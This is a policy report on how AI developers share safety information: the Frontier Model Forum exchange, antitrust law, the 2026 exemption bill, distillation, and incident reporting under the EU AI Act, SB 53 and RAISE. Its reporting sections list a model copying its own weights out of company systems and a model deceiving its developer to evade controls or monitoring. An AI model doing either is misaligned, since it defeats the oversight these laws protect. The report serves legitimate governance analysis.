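- Safeguards: improving defences against known methods of attack.
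- Safety research: promoting responsible development and making independent evaluations possible.
- Safety guidance: writing internal policies and compliance procedures.
- Monitoring: spotting unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse.
- Vulnerability assessments: finding and repairing flaws in the recipient's own systems.

All nine descriptions mention safety or security, and most add a limit such as "for safety and security purposes only". The description of safety research is the loosest, since "responsible development" could cover much of what an AI company does. Even a use that is tightly defined can bring a commercial benefit. For example, training a model to resist a rival's list of jailbreaks makes it safer, and may also make it easier to sell to banks and hospitals. The agreement allows this, and it would be hard to get the safety benefit any other way.

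In its public descriptions, the Forum mentions legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but not a duty to remove personal data. The agreement is unpublished, so it may contain such a duty.

### What the exchange has produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads might come from a student or from someone planning an attack.

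In May the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results "promising" and credited the exchange with concrete safety and security improvements across its member companies. It gave no figures in either update. It has not disclosed how many items the members shared, whether all six contributed, how quickly recipients fixed a flaw after a warning, or whether the sharing stopped any attack. It also has not described any improvement in enough detail for an outsider to check.

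Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a repaired jailbreak could help people attack models that still have the same flaw. But a count of warnings or a typical repair time would reveal much less, and the government's system shows why such figures are useful. The system grew tenfold in 2024, but according to DHS OIG, a single company supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants. The Forum's exchange might also depend on one or two members, and its updates wouldn't reveal this.

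### Three limits, three test cases

Between them, the two schemes limit the type of content companies may share, the purposes for which they may share or use it, and the personal data that may remain in it. The table shows how each limit applies to a jailbreak, the identity of a suspected attacker, and an unreleased model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

| | Type of content | Purpose of use | Removal of personal data |
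|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The Forum includes it; the Act may not | Allows repairs but can't prevent a leak | Removes names but not the danger |
| Suspected attacker's identity | Both include it if the person attacked a system | Allows blocking but not unrelated uses | The Act usually lets it stay |
| Unreleased model's score | The Forum includes it; the Act probably doesn't | Allows safety tests but can't make a rival forget the score | No effect |

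The Forum's list explicitly includes jailbreaks. Whether the Act covers them is less certain, because it deals with threats to computer systems and the information on them. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent reveal another customer's files is clearly such a threat. One that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison endangers people but doesn't harm the computer system. It may also breach only the chatbot's terms of service, and the Act excludes actions that solely violate consumer terms.

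A developer could reply that the jailbreak reveals a security vulnerability, which under the Act need not harm a system. That is plausible, but Congress wrote the definition in 2015 without such models in mind, so a cautious lawyer might advise against relying on this argument.

Limits on content and limits on use both allow a rival to receive the jailbreak and repair its own model. Removing personal data would protect anyone named in the prompt, but the prompt's wording would still be dangerous, so the companies also have to restrict who can see it and store it securely.

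The Act's removal duty normally protects the people an attacker targets, because nobody needs their names to stop the attack. It protects the suspected attacker much less, because other companies often need the suspect's email address or account name. This is sensible if the suspicion is correct, but if it is wrong, several companies may receive an innocent person's details, and each may close that person's account. Neither the Act's definition of an indicator nor the Forum's published categories sets a standard of proof.

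The Forum's agreement explicitly allows members to profile attackers, but only for safety and security. A member that used such a profile to decide whom to hire, for example, would break that limit, but the company that supplied the information might never learn of it. The Forum's definition of a threat covers people who try to break into or manipulate a model, which arguably excludes a fraudster whose requests for fake invoices never run into a safeguard.

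The capability score is the hardest of the three cases because it contains no personal data but is commercially sensitive. Suppose a developer finds that its next model scores 80% on a test of skills useful for making biological weapons, while its current model scores 45%. If it shared these scores, other developers could take them as a warning and test their own models before release. They would also learn that the new model exists and could guess how much more capable it is in general.

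Under the Act, the score would probably not count as an indicator, since it describes a model's abilities rather than an attack or a security flaw. The Forum includes dangerous capabilities among its categories, so its members may share the result. The limit on use would forbid them to change their release plans because of the result, except for safety reasons. This limit would be almost impossible to enforce, because a company's managers cannot forget the result, and outsiders could not tell why they moved a launch date.

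A developer could limit what it reveals by sharing less precise test results. It could tell other companies that a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold, and describe the test, without giving the score or the model's name. The other companies would still know what to look for in their own models.

### The case for a narrow agreement

The Frontier Model Forum defends its three categories on practical grounds. A narrow agreement connects technical teams working on the same problem and gives them information they can act on, so they find the exchange worth their time and keep taking part. A vague agreement could overload participants, and an important warning could still be missed because no one is responsible for receiving it.

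Experience under the 2015 Act supports part of this argument. IC OIG reports that the Energy Department saw "information-sharing fatigue" among companies that received too many indicators with too little explanation. The Commerce Department found that many indicators lacked the context to show whether they were still relevant. One Treasury team received information weeks or months after the attackers had been active.

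But the Act also has a fairly narrow definition of what companies may share, and the number of participants in the government's system still fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. The DHS OIG report faults the department for doing too little to recruit new participants. A narrow definition can exclude irrelevant types of information and still let through millions of items of the permitted type. The Forum may be avoiding this problem because it has only six members, whose specialists can talk to each other. It plans to invite other frontier AI companies, which will test whether narrow categories are enough in a larger group.

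The main drawback of a narrow agreement is that a company may notice something worrying before it can tell what it is. Suppose a developer sees a small rise in long, late-night conversations in which users seem to lose touch with reality. Nobody has attacked the model, and it has no new dangerous capability. The pattern could fit the wording of the agreement's first category, as a weakness that compromises the model's safety. But the Forum says the agreement is for the most serious and distinctive risks of frontier AI, and its examples are mostly about attacks and weapons. An employee considering a warning could reasonably conclude that the agreement does not cover it.

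The 2015 Act leaves more room for this kind of uncertainty, at least in cybersecurity. Its definition includes "anomalous" patterns that appear to come from an attacker or to reveal a vulnerability. DHS and DOJ say a company may share alarms from industrial equipment before anyone has found the cause, if the alarms seem connected to a cybersecurity threat. The Act's list also ends with a general entry for any other attribute of a threat. The Forum has published no equivalent for its agreement.

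The Forum advises leaving near misses and other early warnings mostly to voluntary sharing. But the agreement, which is the Forum's own voluntary channel, accepts these warnings only if they fit one of the three categories. Under that advice, a warning that fits none of them would be neither reported to an authority nor shared through the Forum.

Companies can still contact each other directly, but without the legal arrangements that took a year to negotiate. One remedy would be a fourth category for unexplained patterns, with stricter limits on detail. A developer could describe the late-night conversations in a paragraph, without any chat logs, and ask whether others had noticed the same pattern. If two had, the companies could agree on what further information they needed. This would produce some false alarms, but six companies could probably manage them.

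Nobody outside the Forum can tell how much the present categories leave out, because the Forum has not published a count of how often members wanted to share something that did not fit them.

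## Can competitors share safety information without colluding?

The members of the Frontier Model Forum sell competing products, so anything they tell each other has to comply with competition law (antitrust law in the US). The law allows rivals to talk but forbids them to agree not to compete, and it treats some exchanges of information as a step towards such an agreement. Most safety warnings carry little legal risk. Facts such as an unreleased model's abilities or launch date are harder to judge, because they matter both to safety and to a rival's business plans.

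### How information softens competition

Companies can stop competing hard without an explicit deal. Suppose developers A and B each have 10 million subscribers and each charge $20 a month. If only one raises its price to $25, it loses 3 million subscribers, 1 million of them to the other. If both raise their prices to $25, each keeps 9.6 million. The table shows A's monthly revenue in this invented example.

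| | B charges $20 | B charges $25 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $20 | $200 million | $220 million |
| A charges $25 | $175 million | $240 million |

A does best by matching B, but it has to guess what B will do. If p is the probability that B will charge $25, A gains by raising its own price only if:

240p + 175(1 − p) > 220p + 200(1 − p)

This holds when p is above 5/9, or about 56%. If A is less sure than that, it keeps its price at $20. But if someone from B mentions that B's price will go up in May, and A believes it, p rises almost to 1 and A raises its price too. As a result, 19.2 million people pay $5 more, even though neither company has promised anything.

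Companies that already have a secret price agreement can also use exchanges like this to catch anyone who breaks it. Hua and Belfield (2021) describe this harm in *AI & Antitrust*, a study of how EU competition law applies to AI companies. Their list of sensitive information includes research results, product plans and customer lists, as well as prices, costs and sales.

Sharing release dates and capability plans can weaken competition, as sharing prices can. A developer that knows its rival's next model is six months away can postpone its own and keep charging for the old one. It might also use the extra time to test its new model more thoroughly, so the same disclosure can make a product safer and weaken competition, whatever the motive behind it.

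### Illegal in itself, or judged by its effects

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains the two main standards that courts apply. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, meaning that a court presumes they do harm and does not consider the companies' reasons. Two developers that agreed to charge a minimum price so they could fund safety research would probably be breaking the law, even if they spent all the extra revenue on that research.

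Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They examine an agreement's purpose and effects to decide whether its benefits to competition outweigh the harm. They would usually apply this standard to an information exchange that is not part of a price-fixing or similar deal.

Safety is an awkward argument in an antitrust case because the benefits that count are benefits to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks that decision arguably prevents courts from weighing other benefits against a loss of competition. A developer might therefore have a stronger case arguing that cooperation gives customers a more reliable product than arguing that it prevents a disaster.

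EU law makes a similar distinction, treating some agreements as restrictions "by object", which are so harmful by nature that regulators don't have to prove their effects. In principle, companies can still defend any agreement if it meets four conditions: it brings a real improvement, consumers share in the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and enough competition remains. The indispensability condition resembles the necessity test in data protection law, since both depend on whether a lesser measure would be enough. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

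### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

The table combines Felstead's analysis of US law with Hua and Belfield's of EU law. The ratings simplify both.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing because a law requires it | None | The companies are obeying the law |
| One developer pausing by its own choice | Low | There is no agreement |
| Sharing incident reports, or testing each other's released models | Low | It reveals little about future plans |
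| Independent body monitoring several developers | Low, if it keeps their secrets | Rivals see only its conclusions |
| One developer monitoring a rival's unreleased work | Medium | It exposes research and technology |
| Telling rivals how much computing power a company uses | High | Computing is a large part of a developer's costs |
| Warning rivals before a release | High | It reveals plans and invites an agreed delay |
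| Shared auditor whose findings oblige every developer to pause | High, but defensible | One company's failed test holds back another's product |
| Contract to pause together | Highest | It looks like an agreement to restrict output |

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Felstead points out that these tests were limited because the models were already public. Tests on unreleased models could find problems earlier, but each company would learn more about the other's plans.

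Hua and Belfield list four conditions that lower the risk of an exchange: the information is already public, it combines figures from several companies, it is old, or the companies involved have only a small share of the market. Useful safety warnings tend to meet none of these conditions. A warning about a new model's ability to help make weapons is most valuable while it is secret, specific and recent, and when it comes from a leading developer. The European Commission generally regards data as historic once it is more than a year old, but by then a warning about an AI model may be useless.

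The paper's main remedy is an independent body that examines the confidential material and releases only its conclusions. The body cannot simply pass one company's secrets to another. In 2008 an EU court upheld a finding that AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, had broken competition law by helping to run a chemicals cartel, although it did not sell the chemicals. When a trade association circulates sensitive information, the law also treats this as an exchange among its members, so sending a launch date through the Frontier Model Forum would not make it safe to share.

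Sometimes only a competitor has the skills to do the monitoring. In that case, Hua and Belfield would limit the information shared to what the task strictly requires, and restrict how the competitor uses it through contracts and internal safeguards.

The paper expresses more concern about a "heads-up", in which a developer tells rivals about a model before releasing it so that they can point out safety problems. This reveals future plans and gives the companies a chance to agree to delay the release. It would also be hard to prove that the practice had reduced misuse. The paper suggests that an independent organisation could review the model against fixed criteria instead.

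### The September 2026 lawsuit

An alleged agreement to slow AI development is before a court. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

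Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and its policy chief then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. This argument could discourage other companies from asking officials what the law allows.

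Much will depend on whether there was an agreement. A company that slows down independently does not break Section 1, and Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat rivals as conspirators merely for adapting to each other's conduct. Three executives who publicly agree with a rival's essay may only share the opinion in it. The weeks of joint work could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but sincere concerns would be no defence under the *per se* rule. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the court had not certified the case as a class action by 3 October.

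The plaintiffs are challenging an agreement to slow down, not exchanges of jailbreaks or incident reports, so a ruling in their favour would not make it illegal to warn a rival about a flaw. But exchanging information can be evidence of an agreement. If several developers told each other their launch dates and then all postponed, a court might infer that they had agreed to delay.

### The 2026 bill, clause by clause

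The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect some exchanges of information and some agreements to slow down. U.S. Senators Schiff and Banks introduced it as S. 5105 on 23 July 2026, and nine House members from both parties introduced a House version, H.R. 9914, the same day. The House sent its version to the Judiciary Committee, the last action on record.

**Covered risks.** The exemption applies only to six risks:

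- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, copies or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down.
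- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
- A model is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

A jailbreak that helps someone make a nerve agent would qualify, but one that only helps someone write fake invoices probably would not. An unexplained rise in late-night conversations with distressed users would not qualify either, unless it pointed to one of the six risks.

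Companies that share information must do so in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The U.S. Senate text allows other purposes if they make up no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action, but doesn't define that term. An engineer who sends a rival a list of fraudulent accounts should easily meet this requirement. The company will have more trouble meeting it if a sales manager joins a call with the rival to find out which customers the rival has lost. An earlier draft from the Law Reform Institute, which Felstead quotes, required a safety purpose but didn't include the word "exclusive".

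A recipient must use the information for a covered security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. The bill doesn't list any, but a company could store the information separately, keep product and sales staff away from it, and log who opens it so that a court can check who had access.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption allows. The exemption wouldn't stop someone from suing, and companies would need to record what they shared and why.

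The information-sharing provision does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. This list omits release dates, capability plans and customer lists, all of which Hua and Belfield treat as sensitive. A company could share them if they related to a covered risk and it could prove its purpose. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an older law that reduces the legal risk of joint research, also excludes exchanges about sales, profitability, marketing and distribution, unless the joint project reasonably requires them.

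The ban on sharing cost information could also block a useful warning. Knowing how much computing power was used to train a model helps other developers estimate what the model can do, but computing power is also one of the developer's main costs. The bill makes no exception for such cases.

The bill also lets companies agree to delay or limit AI development, testing, release or use if the only purpose is to reduce a covered risk. Before they begin, they must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not have to wait for a reply, and the bill sets no maximum length for the delay. The summary from Senator Schiff's office mentions notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires it only for delays and limits, not for sharing information. Even if the bill had been law in September,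 a public exchange of support for a slowdown would not have met the notice requirement by itself.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that failed to prove their purpose. The court could also stop companies that acted for the right purpose if their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, a delay might increase those risks by keeping a better defensive tool from hospitals under cyberattack.

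Unlike the 2015 cybersecurity law, the bill does not require companies to remove personal data from what they share. If chat logs related to a covered risk, a developer could send them to a rival with every name included and keep its antitrust protection. Privacy laws would still apply, because the bill creates an exception only to antitrust law. But the 2015 law makes removal a condition of its protections, which gives companies a reason to remove the data even where no other law requires it. Congress could add the same condition to the bill without changing which threats companies may discuss.

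### Distillation: the hard case

Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) is not always an attack. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that people largely accept the practice among researchers who are not building a commercial competitor (Toner (2026)). The objection to distillation is therefore partly commercial. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) reports that US officials estimate unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in lost profits a year.

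Distillation also raises a security concern. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which argues for the bill, explains that a model's safeguards do not reliably carry over to a distilled copy. If the copier publishes the copy's weights, the original developer also can't monitor or block misuse. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. That estimate comes from an organisation whose members lose money to distillation. The UK's AI Security Institute has also found that the gap in cyber capabilities between closed models and those with published weights is narrowing, though distillation may not be the only cause.

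#### What developers shared in 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have published reports on distillation campaigns and also shared information with each other. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that they were using the Forum to help detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. It cited people familiar with the matter, and the companies have not published figures on what they exchanged.

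The cooperation seems to have stopped at detection. Meserole testified that Forum members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Meserole attributed this to antitrust law.

Some developers are outside the exchange. SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum, and neither are any startups or smaller companies. Bloomberg also named only three of the Forum's six members. An attacker blocked by the largest companies could move to a developer that never received the warning.

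#### Separating security from commerce

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies could exchange account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts (prompts converted into codes for matching). This information would help three companies recognise one campaign spread across their services. None of them would need to know how much the accounts paid, how much revenue the others had lost or which legitimate customers used the same features.

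Developers face more antitrust risk when they coordinate their responses than when they work together on detection. Three developers that receive the same evidence might each decide independently to close an account. If they instead agree that none of them will serve the customer, the agreement could look like a boycott, which the bill's information-sharing provision does not permit.

Just Security describes another possible response, in which companies first release their most capable models only to trusted partners, giving outsiders less chance to copy them. It would work only if developers of similar models did the same, since a copier needs access to just one. But an agreement to restrict access resembles a restriction on output, so under the bill the companies would have to notify the Justice Department first.

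It may also be hard to show that a distillation campaign falls within the bill. The first of the six risks covers distillation only when it is done by one of four governments or by an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs. A developer can see thousands of fraudulent accounts without knowing who runs them, and a private Chinese company might not meet the definition. The provision on unauthorised access could help, because it includes systematic querying to copy a model, but the developer would still have to show a substantial risk of one of the listed harms or a link to one of the four countries.

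Even when there are strong security reasons to stop distillation, developers also gain commercially from stopping it, and people who use the cheaper copies may lose. The bill's test is the company's purpose in sharing information, not whether it profited. A company that stood to save a lot of money would have to prove that profit was no more than an insubstantial part of its purpose. Judges may find that easier to believe if the company shared only account codes and network addresses than if it also shared a customer list.

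CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes a separate proposal from October to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop guidance on these attacks. One sponsor defended the proposal partly on commercial grounds, saying that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

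### Exemption, guidance or neither?

Supporters of an exemption say that legal uncertainty is the main obstacle. When engineers have only days to fix a flaw, a company's lawyers may block a lawful exchange because they can't confirm in time that it is lawful. Just Security notes that official advice on a particular plan can take months. General guidance from federal agencies would be quicker to use, but it would not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. The September lawsuit, for example, came from subscribers, not the government.

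Supporters also have a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed the cybersecurity law the following year. The people who wrote the article are not neutral, because they drafted an earlier proposal and advised the new bill's sponsors. Google also supports the bill and would benefit from it.

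It is less clear that antitrust law is the main obstacle. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies and people who work for them, and companies have other reasons to keep secrets from rivals, including the competitive pressure and personal rivalries that Just Security itself mentions. OpenAI's willingness to proceed without an exemption suggests that a large company can accept some legal risk when it wants to cooperate, though a startup with one lawyer may be less able to do so.

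Most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Some said that courts could already use the rule of reason to distinguish real safety work from collusion, and several doubted that Congress would write a good exemption. They suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to sue over a plan. The department can still change its mind later. There is also little general guidance, because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have not replaced them.

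The Chamber had asked about companies that coordinate to slow the release of new capabilities, so the answers are stronger evidence against exempting delays than against exempting technical warnings. The case for protecting delays is also weaker because a government can order a delay itself, and companies that obey do not break antitrust law. But unless a general reporting duty applies, a government can't order a company to share a warning about a flaw that only the company knows exists.

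Other critics think that the largest companies want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". One of the Chamber's experts likewise warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. For example, established developers might agree that nobody should release a powerful model without six months of testing. They could afford the wait, but a startup might run out of money, and customers might regard any company that refused to wait as unsafe.

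The bill's burden of proof and its ban on boycotts would offer some protection against this. Startups could also use the exemption themselves, but the bill doesn't require an existing group to admit them or send them its warnings. Hua and Belfield recommend that every company be able to join a monitoring scheme if membership gives a competitive advantage. Congress could apply the same idea to warnings by protecting an exchange only if its members also alert outside developers whose models have the same flaw.

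## What safety information does the law make companies hand over?

Companies can usually choose whether to warn a rival about a safety problem, but some laws require them to report to the authorities. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already do, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A government doesn't compete with the companies that report to it, so these laws raise fewer antitrust problems than exchanges between developers. They still need to specify which events a company must report, how much it must reveal and who else may receive the report.

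### Incident reports in the EU

Two articles of the AI Act require companies to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. Article 73 applies to companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants.

According to the law firm CMS, an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

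- death or serious injury
- serious damage to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights

The word "indirectly" makes this fairly broad. If a screening tool ranks older applicants lower and a manager follows the ranking, the tool has contributed to discrimination without making the final decision. But all four outcomes are harms that have already happened, so a near miss doesn't count.

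The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a company to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. At the latest, it must report within two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else, counted from the day the company or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident.

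The company may send an incomplete report first and the rest later, so the authority can act before a full investigation is done. The company must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

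Sometimes the organisation using a system learns of an incident before the system's maker does. According to Freshfields, another law firm, that organisation takes on the maker's duties under the Commission's draft guidance if the maker doesn't answer within 24 hours.

Few companies are likely to file these reports soon. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It didn't postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, but that duty will cover few systems until the postponed rules on which systems are high-risk take effect.

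The amendments also changed who receives some reports. A company that makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it will usually report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office must then pass the relevant information to the national authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based.

### What the most capable models' developers must report

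Developers of the most capable models already have a reporting duty, but it is much less specific. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days and doesn't list what a report must contain.

The Commission's 2025 general-purpose AI code of practice fills in these details. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the law. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code, incident reports should cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending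 on severity. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

The code also covers some events that have not yet hurt anyone. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

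### The "strictly necessary" limit

European authorities can also ask for information that no company has reported. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets them request only what is "strictly necessary" to assess an AI system's risks and use their legal powers. They must keep trade secrets confidential, protect the data against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

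This applies data minimisation to a regulator, and it covers commercial secrets as well as personal data. Suppose an authority wants to know whether a hiring tool rejects older applicants too often. It can start with a table of decisions by age group. If the table shows a gap, the authority may need some of the applications to find out why, and it can ask for the names to be removed first.

The Act doesn't define "strictly necessary". A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the phrase sets too high a threshold and constrains regulators. The post treats the phrase as a limit on disclosing information, but Article 78 applies it to what authorities may request. The post is right to criticise the missing definition, because a company that wants to delay an investigation can dispute whether each item is necessary. Article 78's reference to the authorities' powers widens what they may request,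 since those powers cover more than safety.

The Commission's requests for information can be wide. Its first ones went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The AI Office sent them on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

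Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity. Copyright has little to do with preventing harm from an AI system, but the Act gives the Commission power to enforce copyright duties. Based on these requests, the Commission doesn't seem to read Article 78 as limiting it to safety.

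The Commission can also use requests to find problems that reporting rules miss, provided it knows what to ask. After an incident at one developer, it can ask the others whether they have the same weakness, even if they have had no incident themselves.

For AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, the July amendments require the office to state the purpose of each information request and to use what it collects only for the AI Act. Under a recital to the amendments, the office needs the company's agreement before using the same information to enforce the EU's law on online platforms.

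### What suppliers owe the makers of high-risk systems

A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't meet its own legal duties without information from the model's developer. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 25* therefore requires the two to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the toolmaker needs to comply. The July amendments explicitly named AI models among the supplies covered and made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Like the other high-risk rules, this one applies from December 2027.

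The article doesn't list what the toolmaker may ask for. Schnurr (2026) proposes a test in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a report for the think tank CERRE. A request is legitimate only if the toolmaker needs the information to meet a specific obligation and asks for no more than the current state of the art supports. The more a component affects the finished system's risks, the more the toolmaker may ask about it. The table applies this test to an invented hiring tool.

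| Request to the model's developer | Purpose | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, and the tests that found them | Managing risk | Yes |
| How accuracy varies between languages | Showing that the tool is accurate enough | Yes, in confidence |
| General content of the training data, and any checks for bias | Meeting data-quality rules | Yes, as a summary |
| The model's weights | Testing the model | No, if access to test it is enough |
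| Names of the developer's other customers | None | No |

Schnurr suggests three ways to share this information, depending on how sensitive it is. A supplier can publish general facts about its product and give test results to customers under a confidentiality agreement. It can show the most sensitive material, such as details of a security flaw, to a regulator or a trusted third party that checks it on the customer's behalf. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) gives no separate legal basis for this last option, because the supplier's duty is to the customer.

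The report argues that without such limits, suppliers could face many speculative requests, which would delay the useful ones. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the report support or input, and Microsoft would benefit from a narrow duty because it supplies AI to other companies. The test is still reasonable, since it follows the article's wording about what is "necessary" for compliance.

Schnurr makes a more questionable recommendation that only suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system should have duties under Article 25(4). Many toolmakers buy from an intermediary, which buys from the model's developer. Under Schnurr's proposal, information would pass along this chain one contract at a time. That is more practical than asking a toolmaker to sign agreements with companies it can't identify, but a warning could stop at any company whose contract doesn't require it to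 pass the warning on.

After an accident, Article 73 requires the toolmaker to investigate but doesn't place the same duty on its suppliers, so they have to help only as much as their agreement under Article 25(4) requires. Schnurr proposes that suppliers also tell toolmakers about serious incidents in other customers' systems that use the same component. For example, if a model misreads one hospital's records, its developer could warn the makers of other medical tools that use it, without naming the hospital.

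### California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it concerns far fewer companies than the EU's high-risk rules. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
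- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law counts only certain causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading human control.

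The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This duty is to report the incident, and whether to tell the police about an individual user is a separate question.

The reporting form requires only four items: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain-language description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. A developer could fill it in without naming a user or revealing how it trained the model. This protects secrets well, but the office may learn much less than the EU would under the code of practice, where reports also cover the root cause and the repair.

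The office or the state's Attorney General may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Normally every three months, large developers also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

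Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including its list of incidents. The main difference is New York's shorter reporting deadline. Developers will have 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred to report it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

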